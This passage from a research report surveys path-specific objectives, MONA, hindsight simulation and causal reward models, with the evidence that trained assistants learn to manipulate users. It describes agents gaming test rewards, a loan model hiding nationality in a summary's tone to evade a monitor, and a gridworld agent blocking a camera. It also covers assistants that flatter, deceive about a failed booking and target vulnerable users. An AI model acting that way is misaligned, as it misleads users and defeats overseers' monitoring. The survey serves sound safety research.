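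The experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. In the first experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rewarded tests for being correct but not for being thorough. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted and wrote code that returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on good-quality hidden tests.

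In the second experiment, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The designers biased the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model scored 1 point for a match and −1 for a mismatch, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 points.

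The ordinary agent scored higher than that and still avoided the monitor's penalty. It described the same facts more negatively for English applicants, who should be rejected according to the biased data, and then inferred the nationality from the tone of its own summary. The MONA agent scored about 0.4. Changing the nationality on the applications greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but didn't affect the MONA agent's.

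The third experiment used a small grid where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. Agents with long horizons learned to block the camera, but the one-step agent did not. When the experimenters added errors to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably, but at some horizons they still performed well without cheating.

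### When approval depends on outcomes

The agent cheated again in the loan task when its approval was based on an actual outcome. A frozen copy of the model read the agent's summary and made the decision, and the agent's approval depended on whether that decision matched the biased data. The agent learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model responded to it. The frozen model resembles a policy baseline because a fixed policy takes the later action. But the agent still wrote what that policy read, so it could still influence the outcome along the path through the decision-maker's judgment.

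Approval can also depend on outcomes indirectly. If an overseer used a prediction market to estimate how well a summary would do, traders might notice the hidden nationality and bid the price up, and the overseer would unknowingly reward the trick. *MONA* therefore recommends that overseers predict an action's value themselves where they can.

The drawback is that the agent doesn't learn good strategies that no overseer would recognize. *MONA*, published in January 2025, advised against using the method for the systems of that time, because the harm they could do was limited. The method also doesn't guarantee that an agent never cheats over several steps, since an action that scores well immediately may happen to set up a later trick.

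### Which designs are special cases

A path-specific objective inserts the baseline value of the delicate state wherever that state matters, both in the reward and in the prediction of later events. The frozen preference model and present-reward scoring insert it only in the reward. If $\bar z$ is the inserted value, $Z(a)$ is the delicate state that action $a$ really produces, and $S_t$ is the rest of the world, the two kinds of score are

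$$\sum_t R\big(S_t(a,\bar z);\,\bar z\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_t R\big(S_t(a,Z(a));\,\bar z\big).$$

They are equal if the delicate state cannot affect the rest of the world, or if the agent acts only once and nothing else happens before the score. The original click example meets the second condition, so the frozen preference model is an exact special case there. It is not exact over many steps with real users, because users behave differently once they have changed. Present-reward scoring must also ignore how corrections affect the agent's later actions. The agent that avoided the user on the grid took this effect into account, which left a causal path open through its own future decisions.

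Counterfactual reward functions fit the path-specific framework more loosely. Farquhar and colleagues interpret them as a policy baseline, but in the path-specific method the simulator supplies the baseline values. A counterfactual-reward agent has to infer these values from what users actually do, so it still has an incentive to press users for information.

Decoupled approval matches the definition for a single step if the delicate state is the rating process. The queried action keeps all its effects except the one on the rating process, which comes from the action the agent actually takes. But the baseline comes from the policy being trained, so standard convergence proofs do not apply. Uesato and colleagues' proofs establish convergence only when tampering shifts all ratings equally. In the third row of the flattery table, the value of flattering depends on how often the assistant already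 flatters, which is the same circularity as in Taylor's shutdown game.

Context swapping fits the definition even more loosely. It weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, because each learner eventually returns to users it has influenced. Counterfactual oracles fit exactly, with nobody reading the answer as the default, if the draw is random and the answer can affect events only through its readers, though Farquhar and colleagues don't list them.

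The method in *MONA* cuts every path through later rewards, including those a path-specific objective would keep, and adds a human forecast that the agent has an incentive to influence, so it is not a special case of path-specific objectives. *MONA* describes the redesigned recommender in the click example as a special case of its own method, with the environment's reward removed.

### Influence within a single step

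These designs protect a judge best when the influence comes before or after the judgment. A person who rates a reply has to read it, so any flattery in it affects the rating directly. In the invented example, the plain reply then gets 6 and the flattering one 8, however rarely the assistant flatters. Ordinary training gives the same result, so decoupling doesn't help. *MONA* has the same weakness, since it cannot prevent an assistant from learning to tell users what they want to hear. The paper recommends combining it with methods that help overseers judge single steps.

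A frozen preference model's training data already reflects manipulation if people clicked or gave ratings after a post had swayed them. Scoring by present or counterfactual preferences avoids this problem only if a program can apply those preferences without showing the person anything. A counterfactual oracle is rewarded only when no one reads its answer, so it has no reader to sway, but this rules out every question that needs a human judge.

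| Design | Path cut | Value used instead | What someone must simulate | Influence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen preference model | Changed preferences → reward | Predictions of a model trained earlier | Clicks on each post | Side effects, and gains from changing what users do next |
| Present reward function | Later reward functions → score | The function in place at each decision | Future states under each plan | The same, plus gradual drift |
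| Counterfactual reward function | Actual corrections → score | The function users would have installed under a safe policy | Future states, and users' responses to the safe policy | Pressing users for information |
| Decoupled approval | Action taken → its own rating | The rating process as a separately drawn action leaves it | Nothing, but the judge must imagine the query's results | Persuasion by the query itself |
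| Counterfactual oracle | Answer → readers → score | Events when nobody reads the answer | Nothing | Effects of the answers people do read |
| *MONA* | Action → later rewards | The overseer's forecast | Nothing, but the overseer must look ahead | Persuading the overseer within the step |

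## Evidence that chat assistants learn to influence their users

Companies train chat assistants on people's ratings of their replies, and a reply can influence the person who rates it. A model may be able to change people's minds, it may try to do so unasked, and its training may have rewarded it for doing so, but each of these claims needs its own evidence. A path-specific objective changes only what training rewards, so it would not remove a model's ability to persuade or any persuasive habits the model acquired in other ways.

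### From a reply to a reward

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text and to imitate good replies, and has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each reply $y$ a score $r(y)$, and usually treats the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ as $1/(1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))})$.
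3. Further training makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

The path from reply to reward runs through the rater's beliefs, the rater's choice and the reward model. A causal diagram of only the step in which the reward model scores replies would leave out the rater, because no person reads those replies. But the reward model learned from the choices of people who had read similar replies. If confident wrong answers convinced those people, the reward model gives such answers high scores.

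Companies can also use feedback from users, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that an assistant usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. But a user's messages reveal something about the person giving the feedback, so the assistant can adapt to that person. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) favors assistants that learn continuously from individual users' ratings and engagement, and considers the risk of manipulation manageable.

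### Scoring by the final judgment

Carroll and colleagues suggest that RLHF resembles an objective they call final reward. It scores every step by the preferences the person has at the end:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where $\theta_H$ is the person's cognitive state after the last step. Raters compare replies after reading them, so any change that the replies cause comes before the judgment.

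In Bob's case, this objective rewards manipulation even if the interaction lasts only one step. Doing nothing earns 10, while showing him a conspiracy theory earns 100 because he gives the rating after the theory has influenced him.

Hindsight can improve a judgment, as it arguably does for Diana once she has exercised, but final reward does not account for how the person came to hold the final view. Carroll and colleagues suggest that RLHF could therefore reward flattery, an authoritative tone and withholding information. They offer this as only one possible reading, and also list RLHF under an objective that scores a single step by current preferences. The final-reward reading fits better when the reply itself changes what the rater thinks.

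### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what an assistant learns from user feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. In each round, the assistant talked to simulated users, language models gave the conversations positive or negative ratings, and training made well-rated replies more likely. The experiments covered four situations:

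| Situation | What earned a good rating | What the assistant learned | Did the reward depend on changing the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Support for the desire | To encourage it | Not necessarily |
| A booking fails, and the user cannot see the error | No mention of the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip | Yes |
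| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks | Yes |
| A user asks a slanted political question | Agreement | To agree with extreme views | Not necessarily |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Similar training also had this effect on Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

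In another version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to give those users harmful encouragement and the others appropriate advice. It could tell the two groups apart from the users' background descriptions, which portrayed the first group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the second as independent. The result did not depend on the descriptions calling anyone gullible. After this training, the assistant scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language.

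Williams and colleagues also let a trained assistant write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user and often expressed a willingness to deceive users for their own benefit. Written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reaches its answer, so these passages are weak evidence of intent.

The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, so the experiment shows what training does if some people rate this way, but not how many real people do. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and produced no significant further increase in harmful behavior.

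The last column of the table matters for path-specific objectives. In the booking case, the assistant earns its reward by making the user believe something false, so holding that belief at a baseline would remove the reward. In the therapy case, a user who already wants encouragement can reward the assistant for it without changing their mind, so holding beliefs fixed would leave that reward in place unless the designer also treated the user's pleasure at being encouraged as delicate.

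### Raters who approved wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a model with RLHF affected real evaluators. In one task, a model based on Llama 2 answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the other, a model wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators did not know whether the work came from the model before or after RLHF.

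Training barely improved correctness, but evaluators approved more of the output:

| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, model of judgments on this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, model of general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
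| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained question-answering model fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests evaluators tended to try. A program computed this model's reward by running two tests, so people's beliefs did not affect the reward, and a path-specific objective that held those beliefs fixed would not have changed it. The code misled people as a side effect of passing the two tests.

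The question-answering results now look much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model received no story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. Wen told them that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either, though those judges had other sources of information.

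Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used general chatbot preferences, but gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the assistant reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the misleading pattern of higher reward with lower accuracy disappeared. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but the pattern did not return. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text.

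They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. They found a milder problem in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut off during training. They also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they object that Wen and colleagues' experiment is little evidence of how strongly that incentive affects assistants under ordinary RLHF. An assistant can gain only by sounding right when it cannot find the right answer, but giving the right answer is a better option when it can. The original set-up may still resemble tasks that are too hard for both the assistant and its judges.

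### The flattering version of GPT-4o

A commercial product provided evidence from real users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's replies had become overly supportive but disingenuous.

OpenAI's longer account, *expanding on sycophancy*, says the update combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially thought that together they had weakened the influence of its main reward signal and might have made the model sycophantic.

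*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model was launched even though some testers thought it seemed slightly "off". Users in trials had rated it well. Those trials measured user ratings and usage patterns, so if people liked flattery in the moment, the trials would favor it, just as training with the new reward would.

This is the most direct evidence that a company's training rewarded an assistant for pleasing users even when that made it less honest. But OpenAI made several changes at once, and its account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It also doesn't show that the flattery earned good ratings by changing what users believed, since some users may just have enjoyed it.

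OpenAI responded by giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could penalize flattery that users come to regret, but it could also reward lasting influence, since a user whose views the assistant has changed may stay satisfied.

### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula for when RLHF makes an assistant agree more often with a user's mistake. Let $A$ be 1 if a reply agrees with the mistake and 0 if it corrects it, and let $\beta$ measure how strongly training pursues the reward. If training reaches its optimum, then

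$$P_{\text{after}}(A=1) - P_{\text{before}}(A=1) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(A,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]},$$

where the covariance and the average are over the original model's replies. Agreement increases if agreeing replies are overrepresented among those with high rewards.

For example, suppose the original model agrees with a mistake 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreeing replies 1 and corrections 0. Training raises agreement to 40% with $\beta=1$ and to 65% with $\beta=2$. A model that never agreed with the mistake before training would not start to, because in this idealized account training only changes how often the model gives replies it could already produce.

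Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the replies that agreed had the higher average score.

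They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward model favored agreement and reduced it on the others. This result supports the predicted mechanism, and it also means the reward pushed the model towards the truth on most prompts.

Sycophancy is an imperfect sign of a control incentive, because raters can reward replies that agree with the user without those replies changing what the raters believe. Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. A path-specific objective would remove the reward for convincing a rater of an error, but a rater who already believed the error would still reward agreement with it.

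### Persuasion in recent models

Recent models can change what people think and do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro in a study of 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model for at least five exchanges, or read cards that favored one side. The model had hidden instructions to argue for one side. For some participants, the instructions also told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, and for others they told it not to deceive.

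The effects depended on the subject:

- On public policy, both versions of the model were more likely than the cards to strengthen people's views and to get them to sign a petition. The two versions did not differ significantly.
- On investments, both versions were more likely than the cards to reverse people's choices and to get them to stake bonus money. Instructions to manipulate further increased the share of people whose views became stronger.
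- On supplements, the model with instructions to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the cards did. The version without them was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing preference.

Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so a test in one country may not predict the effect elsewhere.

In the policy conversations, another language model found at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of replies when the persuading model was instructed to use such tactics, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal of persuading people. The lower figure is some evidence that the model chooses manipulative tactics by itself, although the researchers gave it the goal. The model was not consistently more persuasive when it used these tactics more often. Earlier experiments reviewed by Akbulut and colleagues found that much AI persuasion works through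 facts and evidence, which most people would consider legitimate.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026) compared 13 models in 1,000 invented scenarios, such as choosing a financial product or seeking emotional support. GPT-4o played the user in conversations of four exchanges and also scored each of 15 manipulative strategies from 0 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 all had average totals above 30 out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite its high general ability, so manipulation does not simply increase with ability.

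A hidden instruction set each assistant's main objective, so these scores do not measure unprompted behavior either. Yue and colleagues varied this instruction for two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy lowered its score for encouraging dependence by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03. Telling it to pursue a particular outcome or make the user more dependent raised these scores by 0.70 and 0.36. For GPT-5.4, neither instruction had much effect on how well the simulated user resisted.

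Both studies test finished models, so they cannot show whether training rewarded the tactics. Their scenarios also cannot show how often assistants manipulate people in ordinary use. Asking users would not settle that question, because Shi and colleagues found that people often fail to notice flattery.

### Other explanations

A model could have learned manipulative tactics by imitating people, since the text it is trained to predict includes sales pitches, political speeches and quarrels. Williams and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was unclear how much sycophancy came from this text and how much from reinforcement learning. Both can contribute in Shapira and colleagues' formula, where the model learns from imitation to produce replies that agree with the user, and the reward makes those replies more common.

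Training a model for another quality can also make it sycophantic, even if nobody rates the flattery itself. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Lujain Ibrahim and others in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less reliable, especially with users who seemed vulnerable.

Comparing a model before and after RLHF can show whether training increased a behavior, but not whether it did so by rewarding changes in people's beliefs. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that assistants become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because that person is more likely to share the mistake in the prompt. An experimenter could ask independent raters what they believe before and after they read the replies. If raters who started with the right answer came to believe the wrong one and then rewarded the reply that convinced them, the reward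 would depend on changing their minds. If they kept the right answer but still preferred the reply that agreed with the mistake, they would be rewarding its tone.

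## Applying path-specific objectives to chat assistants

A recommender can find posts that suit a user without changing the user's opinions, so designers can exclude the path through those opinions from its objective and still have a useful product. An assistant that answers questions, however, helps people mostly by changing what they believe. For example, someone who asks how long a laptop runs on one charge wants to form a belief about its battery life.

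### The diagram of a conversation

When a user asks for advice about a purchase, the causal diagram has these arrows:

- message → beliefs, mood and trust
- trust → beliefs
- beliefs, mood and trust → decision
- decision → outcome
- beliefs, mood and trust → rating
- message → rating
- outcome → rating, if the user gives the rating after living with the decision

The direct arrow from message to rating covers qualities people can judge without changing their minds, such as whether a poem rhymes. A user who clicks "thumbs up" at the end of the chat can only guess the outcome, so the rating depends on beliefs the assistant has just influenced.

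Copying the recommender design would mean cutting the arrows from the message to the user's beliefs, mood and trust. That may work when the assistant writes poems, but it would leave almost nothing to reward when the assistant gives advice. Sahbane and colleagues point out that such a cut removes the reward for teaching along with the reward for deception.

Carey and colleagues describe the path-specific score in their slides as "hypothetical approval under safe preferences". The designer of an assistant also has to decide what the hypothetical approver knows.

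### Scoring advice about a laptop

Suppose a user needs a laptop that runs for ten hours and has seen an advertisement claiming that a cheap model does, when it actually runs for six. A more expensive model does run for ten. Suppose also that the cheap laptop would be worth 8 to the user if the advertisement were true, but is really worth 1. The expensive one is worth 6, but the user, who knows nothing about its battery, would guess 4.

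The user gives the advertisement a 50% chance of being true, so the cheap laptop seems worth $0.5\times8+0.5\times1=4.5$. The user believes whatever the assistant states. The assistant can send one of three replies:

- The plain reply gives both battery lives and recommends the expensive laptop.
- The flattering reply praises the user's taste and recommends the cheap laptop without mentioning its battery. The good mood adds 3 points to the user's rating.
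- The false reply states that the cheap laptop runs for ten hours and recommends it.

A rating is the value that the rater expects from the recommended laptop, plus any effect of mood:

| Who gives the rating | Plain | Flattering | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, just after reading | 6 | 7.5 | 8 |
| The user as they were before the conversation | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| A separate judge who knows the facts | 6 | 1 | 1 |
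| A simulated user with mood and trust held fixed | 6 | 4.5 | 8 |
| The user after using the laptop | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary training on immediate ratings favors the false reply. Each alternative removes some of the reward for influence, but not always the right part.

### The user before the conversation

Rating the recommendation according to the user's original beliefs, mood and trust removes every causal path through the user's mind from the objective. This requires predicting how the user would have rated it before the assistant influenced them. Lying to or flattering the user then gets no higher rating than simply recommending the cheap laptop, but neither does informing the user. The assistant gets the highest rating by finding out which mistakes the user already makes and agreeing with them.

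This resembles the initial-preference objective of Carroll and colleagues, who use the term "cognitive state" to include beliefs as well as preferences. They think a plausible way of training language models over long conversations would come close to optimizing this objective.

A designer could keep the original preferences and update only the beliefs, but would then have to choose between true beliefs, which are roughly what the separate judge has, and the beliefs the reply produces.

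### A separate judge

The judge in the example knows both battery lives and what the user needs. It sees which laptop the assistant recommended but not the wording of the reply. This cuts the paths from the user's beliefs, mood and trust to the rating. A program has to reduce the reply to its claims and recommendation, and someone has to supply the facts, but nobody has to simulate the user's reactions.

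The assistant can exploit whatever the judge doesn't see. *Challenges with Partial Observability of Human Evaluators in Reward Learning* (2024) gives an example in which an agent installs software and a person compares two attempts. Both contain an error, and the person rewards the attempt in which the agent hides it. Similarly, if the laptop judge's fact sheet omits a noisy fan, the assistant gains nothing by warning the user about it.

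If the judge reads the reply itself, the assistant can try to persuade the judge too. A second AI system could advise the judge by pointing out errors and attempts at manipulation. Ward and colleagues note in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* that this may make manipulation harder but does not remove the incentive to manipulate, because a path still runs from the assistant's behavior through human preferences to the feedback. Carey and colleagues add that the two systems might collude to manipulate the human.

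### Mood and trust held fixed

A simulated user could read the reply and update their beliefs while keeping their original mood and trust. This follows the idea of splitting a delicate node and cutting only some of its paths. The flattering reply loses its 3 extra points, but the false reply keeps its 8 because a lie works through the user's beliefs, and the designer has left that path open.

Choosing a more skeptical baseline does not help. If the user believes the assistant with probability $t$ and otherwise keeps the original estimates, the plain reply scores $4+2t$ and the false one scores $4.5+3.5t$. The false reply scores higher at every level of trust, and at $t=0$ the assistant gets no reward for informing the user.

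A fact-checker could reject the false reply. The flattering reply would pass because it contains no false claim about the battery, but it would score 4.5, below the plain reply's 6. The assistant could still gain by choosing true statements that leave a misleading impression.

### Ratings after the purchase

Waiting until the user knows the consequences removes the reward for raising false hopes. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the consequences instead, since real people should not have to make bad purchases to train a chatbot. Their method, "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", works as follows:

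1. A simulated user talks to the chatbot and chooses one of three products or none.
2. A world model, here a language model that predicts consequences, reveals information about the outcome, such as whether the product meets the user's requirement.
3. An evaluator compares two such interactions, knowing what followed.
4. Training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely.

Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the state of the world, and $EU(s,z)$ the utility the user can expect when acting from that state of mind. The two kinds of rating estimate different quantities:

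$$\text{foresight}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}[EU(s,z)],\qquad \text{hindsight}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W}[EU(s,z)].$$

Here $b$ is the user's belief about the world, which the chatbot can influence, and $P^W$ is the world model's belief. If the world model's prompt excludes the conversation, the chatbot cannot influence $P^W$, so it has no incentive to distort this part of the rating, even if the world model is inaccurate.

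The user's beliefs still appear inside $EU$ because they affect what the user does. The method cuts the arrow from beliefs to rating but keeps the path from beliefs through the decision and its outcome. This would normally make beliefs a recanting witness, but hindsight avoids that problem by replacing the user's prediction with an outcome, so nobody has to know what the same user would have believed after a different message.

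### The hindsight experiments

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. They used Llama-3.1-70B as both the simulated user and the world model, and trained smaller Llama models on 10,000 comparisons per task. The chatbot had access to each product's features, but the user had to ask about them.

The researchers measured true utility separately from ratings. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the user's requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scored 1.

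When a chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell, becoming negative in the shopping task. In one example, this chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none on offer did. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for a shopping study:

| Training feedback | Immediate rating (1 to 5) | Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | True utility | Regret rate |
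|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People were almost equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned whether their purchases met the requirement. A company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the more honest one.

The benefit partly carried over to other tasks. On a sycophancy benchmark where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, and the version trained with hindsight scored 0.667. These differences are small, but neither version was trained on sycophancy itself.

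### How an assistant could game hindsight

The experimenters assigned each participant a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and participants could ask the chatbot only about that feature and the price. Each chatbot had generated its answers in advance. The chatbots therefore had little chance to change what participants wanted. In ordinary use, a chatbot can effectively improve people's later ratings by changing their standards.

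Suppose the laptop assistant admits that the cheap laptop lasts six hours but persuades the user that serious professionals always carry a charger. If the user comes to value the laptop at 7, this reply scores higher than the plain one even in hindsight. The rating is the same whether the reply was good advice to someone who never needed ten hours or talked the user out of a real need. Carroll and colleagues find this weakness in scoring by a person's final preferences.

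Scoring the outcome by the requirement the user stated beforehand would remove that reward. Liang and colleagues measured true utility this way, although they used the measure for evaluation, not training. But an assistant scored this way would get no credit for helping users discover that they had asked for the wrong thing.

The assistant can also influence the rating through other paths. The evaluator in their method considers the conversation as well as the outcome, so the assistant's charm can still affect the rating. In the user study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so an assistant trained on such ratings could talk someone out of an excellent purchase without the rating reflecting the loss.

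Outcomes also do not show how the assistant influenced the user. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which studies belief change in manipulative conversations, gives a chatbot hidden aims that are either harmful or prosocial, such as encouraging healthy coping strategies. The instructions about manipulation are the same in both conditions. A hindsight rating could reward the prosocial version for its results, even if the user objected to the method.

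### Causal reward models

Some recent reward models use causal ideas to remove rewards for flattery, but they block a different causal path than path-specific objectives do. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2025) aims for a reward that would stay the same if an irrelevant feature of the reply, such as its length, were different. Pairs of replies that differ only in that feature are hard to write, so the method enforces a weaker condition. It groups replies by the feature and penalizes the reward model when the distribution of rewards differs between groups.

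In a test on sycophancy, researchers added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the preferred reply in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected reply in the other 20%. After training with an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled replies contained the phrase for 92.67% of test prompts. This fell to 19.78% with the best causal version of the reward model, which applied the penalty separately to preferred and rejected replies.

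The users in these prompts had suggested the correct answer, so the experiment measured how the model phrased its replies more than how readily it endorsed mistakes. Wang and colleagues also note that they use "true" causality to mean what the user believes to be true. A reply that changed that belief could still be rewarded.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model without requiring the designer to name the irrelevant features. The model divides its internal representation of a reply into two parts and computes the reward from only one. A second predictor estimates people's preferences from the other part, and training adjusts the representation to make that predictor fail.

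Yang and colleagues tested robustness to flattery by attaching the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" mostly to preferred replies in the training data. On test data that also contained the phrase, an ordinary reward model trained this way predicted human preferences 11.4 percentage points less accurately than a version trained on clean data. For the causal model, the difference was 1.7 points. The phrase neither praises the user nor agrees with a mistake, so this is evidence about robustness to a superficial cue. The researchers leave conversations with several exchanges to future work.

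A causal reward model can exclude features that merely accompany good replies, but successful persuasion causes approval. If raters preferred the false laptop reply because they believed it, a model that correctly captured the causes of their preferences would still reward the lie.

### Deception and threats in small games

No published experiment appears to have trained a large chat assistant on a full path-specific objective. Sahbane and colleagues' two signalling games are much smaller settings, each with one step and another player whose policy is fixed.

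The definition of deception comes from *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Ward, Everitt and others. An agent deceives someone about a claim if it intentionally causes that person's decision, the person falsely believes the claim, and the agent does not believe it. A person believes a claim if they act as though they had observed it to be true and would have acted differently had they observed it to be false.

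By this definition, even the flattering laptop reply could be deceptive, although it never mentions the battery. The user buys the cheap laptop, as they would have if they had seen it run for ten hours, but they would not have bought it if they had seen it stop at six. If the assistant knows the real battery life and flatters the user to bring about the purchase, all three conditions hold.

Checking for deception allows an assistant to inform people, which cutting every path through beliefs does not. In Sahbane and colleagues' version, called shielding, training starts from a policy that the designer knows to be safe. A better-scoring policy replaces it only after being checked for deception in every possible situation in the game. An assistant's designers could not check every possible conversation, so they would have to rely on samples.

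An assistant might also manipulate one person to change what another assistant learns. For example, a seller's assistant could pressure a buyer into misstating their needs to the buyer's assistant. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) analyzes this problem with a worked example, but does not use a path-specific objective or train any agents.

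In one example, two people each have an assistant that can make 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each of two types. Each person gives weight $\theta$ to the first type and $1-\theta$ to the second, and their assistant has to infer this weight from what people say. One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines to get the other person to misstate their preference.

The proposed remedy is to have the assistants assume that the two people's weights differ by less than $1/18$. If the people then freely name different types, their weights lie on opposite sides of $1/2$, so each person's weight on their favorite type is below $5/9$. This makes 90 vaccines of that type worth less than $90\times5/9=50$, while making 50 of each type is worth exactly 50. The other person's honest answer now helps the assistant choose, and a threat would destroy that information.

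Rohin Shah, commenting on Ward's 2022 forum post of the same title, objected that this is at best a temporary solution, because an assistant that has learned all it can about the reward may go back to manipulating people. The paper acknowledges that the protection weakens as uncertainty falls, and adds that an assistant might interrogate people for more information. Holding the other person's statement at a baseline would remove the assistant's incentive to threaten them, but also its incentive to persuade them to state their needs more clearly.

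### How faithful simulated users need to be

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that experiments cannot identify path-specific effects over more than one step, so scoring a conversation with several replies would require a simulator. Training can exploit errors in how simulated users react to messages, so these errors matter more than an inaccurate baseline.

In the laptop example, suppose that users who check the false claim buy the expensive laptop instead. If 20% of real users check, the average outcome after a lie is $0.2\times6+0.8\times1=2$, compared with 6 after the plain reply. If 90% of simulated users check, the average in the simulator is 5.5. Overly skeptical simulated users therefore make lying look almost harmless, and a small gain elsewhere in the score could outweigh the 0.5 loss.

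Holding mood fixed is also difficult if the simulated user is a language model. Instructing the model to stay in a neutral mood doesn't remove the causal link between flattery and its ratings, since it still reads the flattering words and may rate them higher. A designer could rewrite every reply in neutral language before the simulated user reads it, but the assistant might then learn which phrases the rewriting leaves intact.

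Experiments with real people could expose some of these errors. When Akbulut and colleagues compared conversations with cards, they counted a belief as reversed only if the person initially opposed the model's aim, and as strengthened only if the person was initially neutral or in agreement. Designers could give simulated users the same cards and conversations and compare both rates with those of the real participants. A simulator that matched only the average change might make firm opponents much too easy to convert.

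### Memory across conversations

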